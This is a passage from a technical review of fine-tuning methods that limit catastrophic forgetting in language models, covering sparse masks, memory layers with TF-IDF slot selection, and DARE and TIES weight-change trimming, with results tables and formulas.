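SSU forgot little even though it learned the new languages about as well as full fine-tuning did. At 7B, it matched or beat full fine-tuning on all four tests in the new languages (translation, summarization, reading comprehension and exam questions). At 13B, it was ahead on two and slightly behind on the other two. AdaLoRA also retained English well, but its translation score ended up a little below the original model's, so its retention is no evidence of a better trade-off.

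The losses behind these averages varied widely between tests. The AlpacaEval score, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4, fell from 32.6% to 27.0% with SSU and to 10.4% with full fine-tuning. The score for following instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, barely changed with SSU but fell by about a third with full fine-tuning. On HumanEval, the programming test, the 7B model lost 10.4% of its score with SSU and 49.7% with full fine-tuning.

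Some of the damage came from models using the wrong language. 7B models trained with GMT mixed languages in 16.9% of their responses to English questions, compared with 6.4% for HFT and 1.0% for SSU. One HFT model trained on Igbo mixed English and Igbo when explaining how to look after a wooden table. Mixing languages could hide knowledge the model still has, much as Harmon and colleagues found with their code-trained model.

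The safety scores come from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite. SSU almost exactly preserved the 7B model's average. At 13B, the average fell from 0.821 to 0.805 with SSU and to 0.737 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on Hausa lowered the 13B score the most, to 0.657, while SSU kept it at 0.797. GMT did no better than full fine-tuning at 7B, so leaving half the weights out of each update isn't enough by itself to protect safety. All of this training used ordinary web text, so the scores measure how much safety behavior erodes by accident, which may be very different from the effect of deliberately trying to remove it.

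### Columns, rows and individual weights

Yamaguchi and colleagues also kept the scoring rule and the 50% density but changed the shape of the mask. They did this for the 7B model and Igbo:

| What the mask freezes | Following instructions | AlpacaEval | Safety | Translation into Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model, untrained) | 0.675 | 32.6 | 0.851 | 23.0 |
| Whole columns | 0.670 | 25.0 | 0.851 | 37.1 |
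| Whole rows | 0.548 | 11.3 | 0.846 | 36.9 |
| Individual weights | 0.457 | 7.7 | 0.829 | 38.3 |

Freezing random columns protected the model better than freezing the individual weights with the highest scores, even though the mask for individual weights follows the scores more closely. With random columns frozen, the model kept an instruction-following score of 0.564. Yamaguchi and colleagues' explanation is that column freezing preserves complete pathways for important features.

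Curvature suggests a more specific reason. If training moves $\theta_{ij}$ by $\delta$, output $i$ shifts by $\delta$ times the value of feature $j$. Squaring that shift and summing over the sample tokens gives $\delta^2 \lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, which doesn't depend on the weight's size. Size matters when deleting a weight only because deletion moves it all the way to zero. By this measure, every weight in a heavily used column is equally sensitive to a given movement, but a mask that freezes only the highest-scoring weights leaves the small ones in those columns free to move.

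Two of their other results fit this explanation, though they didn't test it directly. Scoring columns by average squared activation, ignoring weight size, reduced scores on English-only tasks by 4.3%, close to the 4.0% for the standard formula. Scoring by weight size alone reduced them by 17.9%, more than the 13.5% for random columns.

Fisher information, the importance measure in elastic weight consolidation, did about as well as the standard formula, with a drop of 3.5%. Its estimates for individual weights can be badly overconfident, but summing them over a column may average out some of the errors. Cutting the old data from 500 samples to 128 changed the results only slightly, as did replacing the model's own instruction data with Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The Alpaca result is useful because developers often don't publish the data they used to train their chat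 models.

### Would gentler full fine-tuning do as well?

The main weakness of this comparison is that every method used the same learning rate, 0.00005, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say they didn't search exhaustively over settings for any of them. Full fine-tuning might have forgotten much less at a lower rate.

The results with random columns give some reason to suspect this. Training them produced nearly as much learning as full fine-tuning and about half the forgetting. Under the quadratic model, a random mask can't do that if the gain on the new task keeps growing in proportion to the weight change. But if the new-language scores had already levelled off, further weight changes would add forgetting and no new ability, and freezing half of the columns would mostly prevent those changes. A lower learning rate or a shorter run could do the same without a mask.

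An experiment with a tenth of the data provides a partial check. It trained the 7B model on 20 million tokens of Igbo, and full fine-tuning on that smaller set can stand in for a gentler dense update. Here it is next to SSU with the full 200 million tokens:

| Test | Full fine-tuning, 20M tokens | SSU, 200M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| AlpacaEval | 17.1 | 25.0 |
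| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.685 | 0.756 |
| Safety | 0.835 | 0.851 |
| Translation into Igbo | 30.9 | 37.1 |
| Igbo reading comprehension | 0.341 | 0.401 |

The short dense run learned less Igbo than SSU and still lost more English ability on these tests, though two other English tests came out almost even. So training on less data isn't enough to make full fine-tuning match SSU. The paper doesn't include a dense run over all 200 million tokens at a lower learning rate, which would be a stronger baseline.

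The advantage was also smaller on a newer model. When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Igbo experiment with OLMo 3 at 7 billion weights, English scores fell by an average of 5.9% with full fine-tuning and 1.1% with SSU. But Igbo scores rose by about 21% with full fine-tuning and 17.3% with SSU, so this time some of SSU's better retention of English may have come from learning less Igbo. Safety scores were nearly the same, at 0.778 for full fine-tuning and 0.781 for SSU.

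Changing the density moves SSU along a similar trade-off. As the frozen share rose from 0% to 87.5%, English abilities generally held up better and Igbo scores tended to fall. Scores on Igbo exam questions dropped sharply once the mask froze more than 37.5% of the columns. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend freezing at least 60% when keeping old abilities matters most, and less than 40% when learning the new language does. HFT followed a similar pattern with lower scores. Models trained with GMT forgot English at every density tested.

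### Half fine-tuning and what random freezing can do

Hui and colleagues tested random freezing in a more typical setting, using half fine-tuning (HFT) to train Llama 2 on a large collection of instructions and answers. HFT trains two of the four attention matrices in every layer. Each feed-forward block has three matrices, so HFT trains two of them in half the layers and one in the others. Freezing entire matrices lets the training code skip some gradient calculations, and training took about 30% less time.

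They measured new learning with six tests of general ability, including reasoning, coding and exam questions, and forgetting with three sets of factual questions:

| Model | General ability, 7B | Factual questions, 7B | General ability, 13B | Factual questions, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 34.4 | 22.9 | 45.0 | 15.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.0 | 14.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| HFT | 42.9 | 18.1 | 50.1 | 7.8 |

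At both sizes, models trained with HFT learned more and forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, but they still forgot a lot. The 7B model lost 4.8 points on factual questions, compared with 8.2 under full fine-tuning, and the 13B model lost about half its original score. These numbers may exaggerate how much knowledge was lost, because the tests count only exact matches with a reference answer. The pretrained 13B model also scored lower on the tests than the pretrained 7B model, which suggests that they partly measure how a model phrases its answers.

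Freezing half of the weights during training, as HFT does, also worked better than training all of them and resetting half afterwards. At 7B parameters, the reset model scored 40.4 on general ability and 16.0 on factual questions, both lower than HFT's scores.

How a random mask is spread across the model affects forgetting. Hui and colleagues trained the 7B chat version of Llama 2 on eight tasks in a row. Backward transfer, the average change in earlier tasks' scores by the end, was −10.2 points with full fine-tuning and −5.6 with HFT, which drew a new half of the weights for each task, balanced within each layer. Freezing every other layer gave −8.3 at about the same density, and picking matrices from anywhere in the model gave −9.2. HFT also had the best final performance across the eight tasks, so its reduced forgetting didn't come from learning new tasks less well. The benefit was smaller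 at 13B, where backward transfer was −9.4 with full fine-tuning and −8.5 with HFT.

Mixing old data into training helped far more than freezing did. With a replay memory that included general instruction data and 10% of the examples from earlier tasks, full fine-tuning of the 7B model had backward transfer of +1.4. Adding HFT raised this to +2.1 and left final performance almost unchanged, but at 13B, adding HFT to replay improved final performance by 2.7 points.

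Measurements of the weights give some support to the idea that random freezing cuts out wasted movement. Weights that HFT trained in all eight rounds moved about as far as they did under full fine-tuning, and weights that it trained less often moved less. In the toy model with a fixed gain, the free weights must move further to make up for the frozen ones. Under HFT they didn't, so the total change was smaller than under full fine-tuning, yet the model performed at least as well on the new tasks. A dense run with a smaller total change might therefore get some of the same benefit.

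### Masks that train less than a tenth of the weights

A 50% mask is only loosely sparse. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried two methods that normally train far fewer weights, again with the 7B model and Igbo. LoTA selects the weights that change most in a short trial run on the new data. S2FT trains a small structured part of certain matrices, by default 1.5% of the down-projection, the last matrix in each feed-forward block.

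| Method | Weights trained | Average drop, English-only tasks | Average gain, Igbo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSU | 50% | 4.0% | 30.7% |
| LoTA | 50% | 19.9% | 31.7% |
| LoTA | 10% | 7.6% | 23.9% |
| S2FT | 1.5% of the down-projections | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| S2FT, eight times the budget | About 12% of the down-projections | 8.2% | 15.0% |

With a tenth of the weights trainable, LoTA learned less and forgot more than SSU with half of them trainable. When both trained the same fraction of the weights, they learned about the same amount, but LoTA forgot five times as much. That makes sense if the weights that change most on the new data include many that the old tasks depend on. S2FT forgot little at its default setting but learned almost nothing, and training more weights led to some learning and more forgetting.

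Training less than 1% of a model's weights through a fixed mask can cause as much forgetting as dense training. When S2FT also trained part of the output matrices in the attention layers, English-only scores fell by 23.1% on average, compared with 20.3% for full fine-tuning averaged over all five languages. School mathematics scores fell by 61.6% and English exam scores by 36.4%, although full fine-tuning lowered AlpacaEval scores more. The model gained little in return, since its Igbo reading comprehension and exam scores also dropped.

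A mask can also select whole attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that control which earlier tokens the model draws information from. In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train 10% of the heads and freeze everything else, including the feed-forward blocks. To choose the heads, they train a copy of the model for 20 steps on 100 examples and select those whose weights change most. Attention holds about a tenth of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model Qwen 2.5, so the method trains on the order of 1% of the model.

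They trained this model on a tenth of UltraChat, a large set of conversations, and tested it on science questions and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects:

| Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.23 | 88.14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.34 | 61.89 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 63.12 | 71.56 |
| 10% of attention heads | 67.45 | 78.23 |

Training the selected heads reduced the drop in MMLU score from 17.9 points to 6.8. But Chen and colleagues report no score for chat quality after this training, so the results don't show whether the three methods learned equally well. Their other experiments make it less likely that the smaller drop came from learning less. With a tenth of the training data for school mathematics, the same model scored 82.56 after training selected heads, 80.05 after full fine-tuning, 79.45 with LoRA and 72.89 after training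 random heads. They didn't measure forgetting for random heads, so it isn't clear whether choosing the right heads protects old abilities or only helps with new ones.

The fall of nearly 18 points under full fine-tuning is also surprising, because Hui and colleagues' full fine-tuning on instruction data raised Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 41.6 to 48.5. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that the dense run may have used poor settings. Chen and colleagues list one initial learning rate, 0.00002, for all their models.

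*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a model learning more and forgetting less when trained through a mask below 10% density, but this result is also the hardest to explain. The method trains about 5% of the weights at a time. For each weight matrix, it computes the closest matrix of much lower rank, which keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest. It then trains the original weights at the positions where this low-rank matrix has its largest entries. The mask is recomputed periodically, so more than 5% of the weights can change over a full run.

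After sparse fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 averaged 81.8 on seven arithmetic tests, compared with 80.2 after full fine-tuning and 79.4 after LoRA. On commonsense questions, which weren't part of the training, sparse fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning by more than 10% and LoRA by almost 20%. The three methods ranked in the same order on a 3-billion-weight model, with smaller gaps.

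Based on curvature, one would expect the opposite result. Liu and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the weights that LIFT selects in Llama 2 7B, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose sharply. When they added noise to enough of these weights, the model no longer predicted "Spain" as the country Madrid is in. The same noise had little effect on weights selected by other rules. LIFT therefore trains some of the most sensitive weights in the model, and it also moves them further than full fine-tuning does.

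Liu and colleagues think LIFT forgets less because most of the weights don't change, but that can't be the whole explanation, because S2FT changed even fewer weights and still forgot a lot. Random noise tests sensitivity averaged over many directions, whereas training moves the weights in one particular direction, which could be much safer. Liu and colleagues compared LIFT with random selection only on the new task, where LIFT did better. Testing commonsense retention with a random 5% mask would help separate the effect of low density from that of the selection rule.

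In *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, the sparse method trained more parameters than QLoRA and still forgot less. This again suggests that the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to forgetting, but these small experiments were too limited to rule out measurement noise as the cause.

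## Memory layers in which each batch updates only a few slots

In an ordinary weight matrix, every weight helps process every input, so even a well-chosen fixed mask changes weights that old inputs use. A memory layer instead holds a large table of vectors, called slots, and each token reads only a few dozen of them. If the rest of the model stays frozen, changing a slot can't affect a text in which no token reads it, however large the change. Low curvature, by contrast, protects old abilities only against small changes.

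### How a token reads the table

Each layer of a transformer normally has an attention step followed by a feed-forward block. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replace the feed-forward block in a few layers with a table lookup. Slot $i$ has a key $K_i$ and a value $V_i$, both learned in training. The layer turns the token's current internal vector into a query $q$, finds the set $I$ of the $k$ slots whose keys have the largest dot products with $q$, and mixes their values:

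$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i V_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot K_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{q \cdot K_j}}$$

With $k = 2$ and three slots whose dot products are 2, 1 and −1, the layer leaves out the third slot and mixes the values of the first two in proportions 0.73 and 0.27. A gate computed from the token's vector then scales each entry of the result.

Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a faster method that builds each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys each give 1,048,576 combinations, and the layer searches each list separately before combining the best matches.

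Berges and colleagues found that memory layers help most with factual questions. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with 128 billion additional memory parameters came close to Llama 2 7B on these questions, although Llama took ten times as much computation to train. Sharing one memory table among three layers worked best, and replacing more than three feed-forward blocks made the model worse.

### Scoring the slots with TF-IDF

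Training a memory layer is already sparse in one sense, because a batch gives zero gradient to the values of slots it doesn't read. But a batch can read many thousands of slots, including some that are used for many kinds of text. *The Continual Learning Problem* (2025), a blog post by Jessy Lin, gives the example of a model processing "Barack Obama was". Some of the slots it reads may hold information about Obama, while others may help predict which words tend to follow "was". Changing the second kind would affect the model's predictions in many unrelated sentences.

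Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, separate the two kinds of slot with TF-IDF, a formula from document search. Search engines use it to find words that are frequent in one document and rare in most others. Here slots take the place of words and training batches the place of documents:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

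$c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $b(i)$ is how many of those read the slot at least once. The background is 1,000 batches of DCLM, a collection of web text used for pretraining. Here is an invented batch that makes 500,000 reads in total:

| Slot | Reads in this batch | Background batches that read it | Share of reads | Log factor | Score |
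|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 0.004 | 3.86 | 0.0155 |
| B | 10,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.0010 |

The batch reads slot B five times as often as slot A, but slot A scores 15 times higher because ordinary text rarely uses it. A slot that appears in every background batch scores zero.

The training code then updates the values of the $t$ highest-scoring slots and blocks the gradient everywhere else, including the keys and the rest of the model. Every slot the batch reads still contributes to the output. The code ranks the slots again for each batch, so the method works without marked task boundaries. It needs old data only once, to collect the background counts.

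### Learning 1,000 facts one at a time

Lin and colleagues pretrained a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer in place of the feed-forward block in the 12th of its 22 layers. The memory layer's table had a million slots of 1,024 numbers each, and for every token the model read 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. They turned 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, into statements and trained the model on them in sequence. Each batch held 64 paraphrases of a single fact, and training updated the top 500 slots.

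The test for forgetting was NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

A second experiment used richer training data. The model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, seeing many rewritten versions of each, with $t$ raised to 10,000. The best full fine-tuning and LoRA runs answered questions about the passages as well as sparse memory did, but they still forgot more.

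Lin and colleagues also traced each method's tradeoff between learning and forgetting by varying the learning rate, LoRA's rank and scaling, and the number of trainable slots. Sparse memory had the best tradeoff, keeping more of its HellaSwag accuracy at a given level of new learning. The model with a memory layer started with higher scores, because the memory had helped it retain facts in pretraining, but this can't explain the low forgetting. Fully fine-tuning the same model raised its prediction loss on school mathematics to 3.87, while sparse updates kept it below 1.5.

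The first experiment is unusually hard for dense methods because each batch of 64 paraphrases trains every weight on one fact. Developers would normally shuffle the facts together or mix in old data. Lin and colleagues argue that replaying old data becomes impractical as a model accumulates experience, but they don't test it as a baseline. Replay would be a strong baseline, since it helped much more than freezing did in Hui and colleagues' experiments.

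### What the choice of slots contributes

When the model updated every slot read by a batch, it learned about as much as when it updated only the top 500, but it forgot more. Ranking slots by raw read counts, without the background correction, also caused more forgetting. When only the top 50 slots were updated ($t = 50$), raw counts led to less learning and more forgetting than the corrected ranking, and the gap between the two rankings widened.

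When Lin and colleagues took their background counts from the TriviaQA questions themselves instead of web text, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more. Counts from NaturalQuestions worked about as well as counts from web text.

Training can succeed with so few slots because a fact occupies only a small part of the table. To answer a question after training, the model must read at least one changed slot when it processes the question. Lin and colleagues counted the slots shared by a question and all the training paraphrases of its answer, and typically found 100 to 500. For the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, there were 169, and updating the top 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

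A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when a new wording makes it read different slots. In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached new memory tables to a frozen GPT-2. A fixed formula, rather than a learned query, picks the rows from the last two or three tokens, so rewording a sentence changes which rows the model reads. They trained on 50 invented facts, each in one wording, and changed only the rows those sentences used, about 0.08% of the tables. The model completed all 50 training sentences correctly, but when asked for the same facts as questions, only 5.3% of its responses contained the right answer.

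Training the shared matrices that process the retrieved rows raised this to 28.7% but also increased drift on unrelated text. Even then, no response counted as correct under strict scoring, and some of the matches may have been lucky guesses. Gao and colleagues also point out that changing only a few rows can have wider effects, because other texts can use the same rows.

### SGD and AdamW

The 11% figure also reflects a difference in optimizers. Lin and colleagues used the optimizer that worked best for each method, which was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for sparse memory and AdamW (Adam with weight decay) for full fine-tuning and LoRA. When all three methods used AdamW, sparse memory still learned about as much as the others and forgot less. Switching it to SGD reduced its forgetting further.

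AdamW is poorly suited to a mask that changes at every step. It rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a slot that matters little to the batch can move about as far as one that matters a lot. Its momentum keeps moving a slot that is no longer selected, which can't happen under a fixed mask. Weight decay can also shrink unselected slots, just as it can shrink frozen weights. Lin and colleagues mention all three features as possible causes of the poor fit but don't test them separately. According to Lin's blog post, SGD with a very high learning rate, such as 2 or 10, could match AdamW's learning.

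SGD did not rescue the dense methods. These are some of their results with it on the 1,000 facts:

| Method | Learning rate | TriviaQA F1 (new facts) | NaturalQuestions F1 | School mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |
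| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

The first row probably shows the starting scores, since several very low learning rates gave identical results. Relative to that row, LoRA lost about 36% of its NaturalQuestions score with SGD and 71% with AdamW. But LoRA with SGD reached only 0.58 on the new facts, while sparse memory with SGD and the dense methods with AdamW all passed 0.7. Full fine-tuning with SGD had lost almost all of its NaturalQuestions score by the time it reached 0.65 on the new facts. The choice of optimizer therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between sparse and dense training.

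### Adding memory to a model that was pretrained without it

Few released models have memory layers, so a group at the University of Michigan tried adding them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small chat model, in two studies. In the first, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward blocks with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general chat data to restore it before teaching it new facts. The model then learned quickly with sparse updates. Full fine-tuning led to less learning over the same few hundred steps and increased the loss on school mathematics.

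They also proposed a new way to score slots, based on the KL divergence between a batch's use of the slots and the background text's. Leaving out small smoothing terms, the score is

$$p_{\text{batch}}(i) \cdot \log \frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i)}{p_{\text{background}}(i)}$$

where each $p$ is slot $i$'s share of use in the batch or in the background text. TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better when the new facts came from TriviaQA, while the KL rule gave more stable results with SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. The evidence is thin, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of its own setup, including whether the repair stage used 10,000 or 20,000 examples.

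In the follow-up, Gupta and colleagues compared two designs, one that replaces the blocks and one that keeps them and adds a memory branch beside each. The branch's output starts at 1% strength, and in some runs training could adjust that scale. They first trained the whole memory on 50,000 general chat responses, then trained 512 slots per layer at each step on MedMCQA, the medical exam questions. They measured forgetting on TriviaQA.

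| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Replaced blocks, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Replaced blocks, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.50 | 20.7 |
| Added branch, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| Added branch, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Added branch, adjustable scale, KL | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
| Added branch, adjustable scale, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |
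| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

Replacing the blocks raised perplexity by about 26% and lowered trivia accuracy by 5 to 8 points, while improving the exam score by only about one point. This is probably because the replacement removed three trained blocks, and 50,000 chat responses were too few to rebuild them. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by including the memory layer throughout pretraining.

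With the added branch and KL selection, the model gained 2.5 points on the exam and lost only 0.4 on trivia. LoRA and full fine-tuning lost 6.3 and 9.3 points on trivia, but they also gained more on the exam, 4.6 and 5.4 points. Among the sparse runs, too, those that gained more on the exam tended to lose more on trivia. The run with the largest exam gain, 3.4 points, lost 3.3 on trivia, though its perplexity didn't change.

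The preparation stage makes the comparison harder to interpret. It trained all 52 million numbers in the memory, while LoRA and full fine-tuning got no similar extra training on general text. The best sparse run ended with slightly lower perplexity than the original model, so the preparation may have improved general language modeling and hidden some later forgetting. Gupta and colleagues don't report scores from between the two stages, which would settle this. They acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of sparse updates from that of the preparation.

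With the added branch, the model usually learned more under KL selection than under TF-IDF, but it also forgot more trivia. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the KL rule keeps choosing the most heavily read slots, some of which may hold facts. To see how this could happen, suppose that in the earlier example slot B accounts for 0.5% of background reads and slot A for 0.001%. The KL scores are then 0.028 for B and 0.024 for A, so the widely used slot scores slightly higher, whereas under TF-IDF it scored far lower.

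The rules may still differ little in practice. The KL run with a fixed scale and the TF-IDF run with an adjustable one both scored 36.9 on the exam. Their trivia scores were 25.2 and 24.5, a gap well within the variation between repeated runs.

### What parameter counts leave out

The memory method in Gupta and colleagues' comparison trains fewer numbers than LoRA or more, depending on whether the count covers one step or the whole run:

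| Method | Numbers trained in one step | Numbers that can change over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory | 1.38 million | 44 million |
| LoRA | 9 million | 9 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 494 million | 494 million |

Over the whole run, sparse memory can change almost five times as many parameters as LoRA trains, yet it forgot less. In the million-slot model, small updates per batch can also add up to a large total change. Updating 500 slots per batch changes 0.05% of the table, but 1,000 facts that each used different slots would change half of it.

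The number of parameters trained per step doesn't predict forgetting either. The replaced and added versions train the same number per step with very different results, as do the TF-IDF and raw-count rankings. Forgetting depends more on how much the changed slots affect the model's output on old text, which depends on how often the model reads those slots when processing that text and how strongly they contribute when it does.

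*When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026) measures how often text from another subject activates a memory that looks up short sequences of tokens, and how much the memory then adds to the model's internal vectors. For the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B, the memory has about 154 million trained weights, compared with 132 million for LoRA at rank 64. After training on medical or news questions, about 26–28% of tokens in the other subject still activated the memory, but the vector it added was on average only 0.08% as long as the model's internal vector. Hou and Wang credit much of this to a learned gate that reduces the memory's output on unfamiliar text. But the gate averaged 0.64 to 0.69 on the tokens that activated the memory, which cuts the output by only about a third, so most of the reduction must come from elsewhere.

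Another comparison, with only one training run per method, used an 8-billion-weight model trained to sort news articles by topic. With a lowered learning rate, LoRA learned the task about as well as the memory, scoring 87.0% to the memory's 86.5%. The model's score on a set of legal reasoning tests fell from 71.9% to 61.1% with LoRA, but was 72.5% with the memory. LoRA did slightly better on the medical and science questions, so the memory's advantage came only from the legal tests.

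Forgetting can decrease even when more parameters change. In *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026) studied a search model that answers a query by generating the identifier of a relevant document. They trained it on five successive batches of new documents. In one setting, LoRA trained about a tenth as many parameters as full fine-tuning but forgot more, with backward transfer of −32.9 points against −25.9. They then added a second stage after each batch, in which they froze the fully fine-tuned model and updated 10,000 slots in an attached memory. They chose the slots using a score similar to TF-IDF and excluded the 10% that earlier queries had used most. This stage changed another 7.7 million parameters using only the new documents, and it improved backward transfer from −25.9 to −9.2.

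## Removing most of a weight change after dense training

Fixed masks and memory layers limit which weights can change during training. A developer can also fine-tune every weight and then set most of the weight change back to zero. This doesn't reduce the resources needed for training, but it works on models that other people have already trained, and the remaining change takes up little space. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, removed 99% of the change from a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, which shrank the file from 418 to 11 megabytes. Developers also commonly trim weight changes before merging, which combines separately trained changes into one model without further training.

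### Dropping entries at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It deletes each entry of the weight change with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \Delta_i/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The average of each entry stays the same, because $(1-p)\cdot\Delta_i/(1-p) = \Delta_i$, but its variance is $\frac{p}{1-p}\Delta_i^2$. At $p = 0.9$, each entry has a 90% chance of being zero and a 10% chance of being ten times its original value, so its standard deviation is three times its original size.

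The model can tolerate this because each output of a layer sums thousands of entries, and their errors partly cancel. Suppose 4,096 entries each shift an output by 0.001, for a total of 4.096. After DARE at $p = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the total is $0.003 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.192$, less than 5% of the shift. If half of the entries raised the output and half lowered it, the total shift would be close to zero, but the noise would still be 0.192. DARE could then work only if the noise were small compared with the pretrained weights' contribution.

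Yu and colleagues tested DARE on models of up to 70 billion weights fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics or code. Dropping 90% of the weight change barely affected their scores. At 99%, a 70-billion-weight mathematics model still worked well, but the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed. Rescaling the remaining changes was essential. With 90% dropped, the cosine similarity between the 7-billion-weight model's internal vectors and those of the full fine-tuned model was above 0.95 with rescaling and about 0.68 without it (1 means the same direction).

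The pretrained weights have to stay in place, though. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of the 13B mathematics model's actual weights instead of its weight change, its GSM8K score fell from 64.2 to 0.4.

### Large changes and large multipliers

DARE fails when the weight changes are too large. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder, which was fine-tuned from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code. WizardCoder's weights mostly differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but many differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping 10% of the changes from Llama 2 reduced WizardCoder's HumanEval score from 63.4 to zero.

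Deng and colleagues prove a bound that covers both ways of failing. For drop rates above one half, the error in a layer's output is, with high probability, at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \cdot \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

where $c_j$ is the change in one weight times the input it multiplies. Larger changes raise the second factor. Going from 90% to 99% dropped raises the first by a factor of 3.3.

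A smaller multiplier reduces the noise but also weakens the average change. With 99% dropped and the standard multiplier of 100, BERT's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 56.2 to 4.3, and its sentiment accuracy fell from 90.3% to 51.0%, about chance. The best multipliers were about 56 for grammar and 30 for sentiment, and tuning the multiplier on validation data brought the scores back to 49.0 and 85.6%. Penalizing large weight changes during fine-tuning worked better, with scores of 57.2 and 88.2% after the same 99% drop.

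Yu and colleagues tested their models on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for, so the results don't show whether DARE reduces forgetting. There is little reason to expect that it does, because DARE approximates the fine-tuned model, including whatever that model has lost. In the quadratic model, the earlier formula for random masks applies, with $1-p$ as the density. When 90% of the change is dropped, the average damage is that of the dense change plus nine times the diagonal damage. A 90% sparse update can therefore harm old abilities at least as much, on average, as the dense change it came from.

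### TIES keeps large entries and picks a sign

The main alternative to random dropping is magnitude trimming, which keeps the largest entries. TIES-Merging, a 2023 method for combining models, starts with this step. It assumes that all the models started from the same pretrained weights, which keeps their internal units matched. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the units of independently trained networks come in different orders, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features.

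TIES first trims the small entries from each task's change. For every weight, it then adds up what is left and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the surviving entries with that sign. Here are two invented changes, with TIES keeping the three largest of five entries in each:

| Weight | Task A | Task B | A trimmed | B trimmed | Sign | TIES result | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
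| 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | + | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | + | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | + | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | −0.025 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | − | −0.3 | −0.3 |

On the first two weights, TIES keeps the full large change that one task needs, while a plain average would roughly halve it. On the third weight, the two tasks need changes in opposite directions, and TIES uses task A's. Fine-tuning on task B lowered that weight by 0.3, but TIES raises it by 0.5, which is worse for B than the plain average.

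DARE can run before TIES or any other merging method. When Yu and colleagues merged three 13B models, one each for instruction following, mathematics and code, adding DARE to TIES raised AlpacaEval from 65.9 to 72.5 and HumanEval from 22.0 to 29.3, but lowered GSM8K from 62.6 to 58.0. On much smaller models, adding DARE to five merging methods changed their average scores by −0.03% to +0.84%.

### Trimming to recover old abilities

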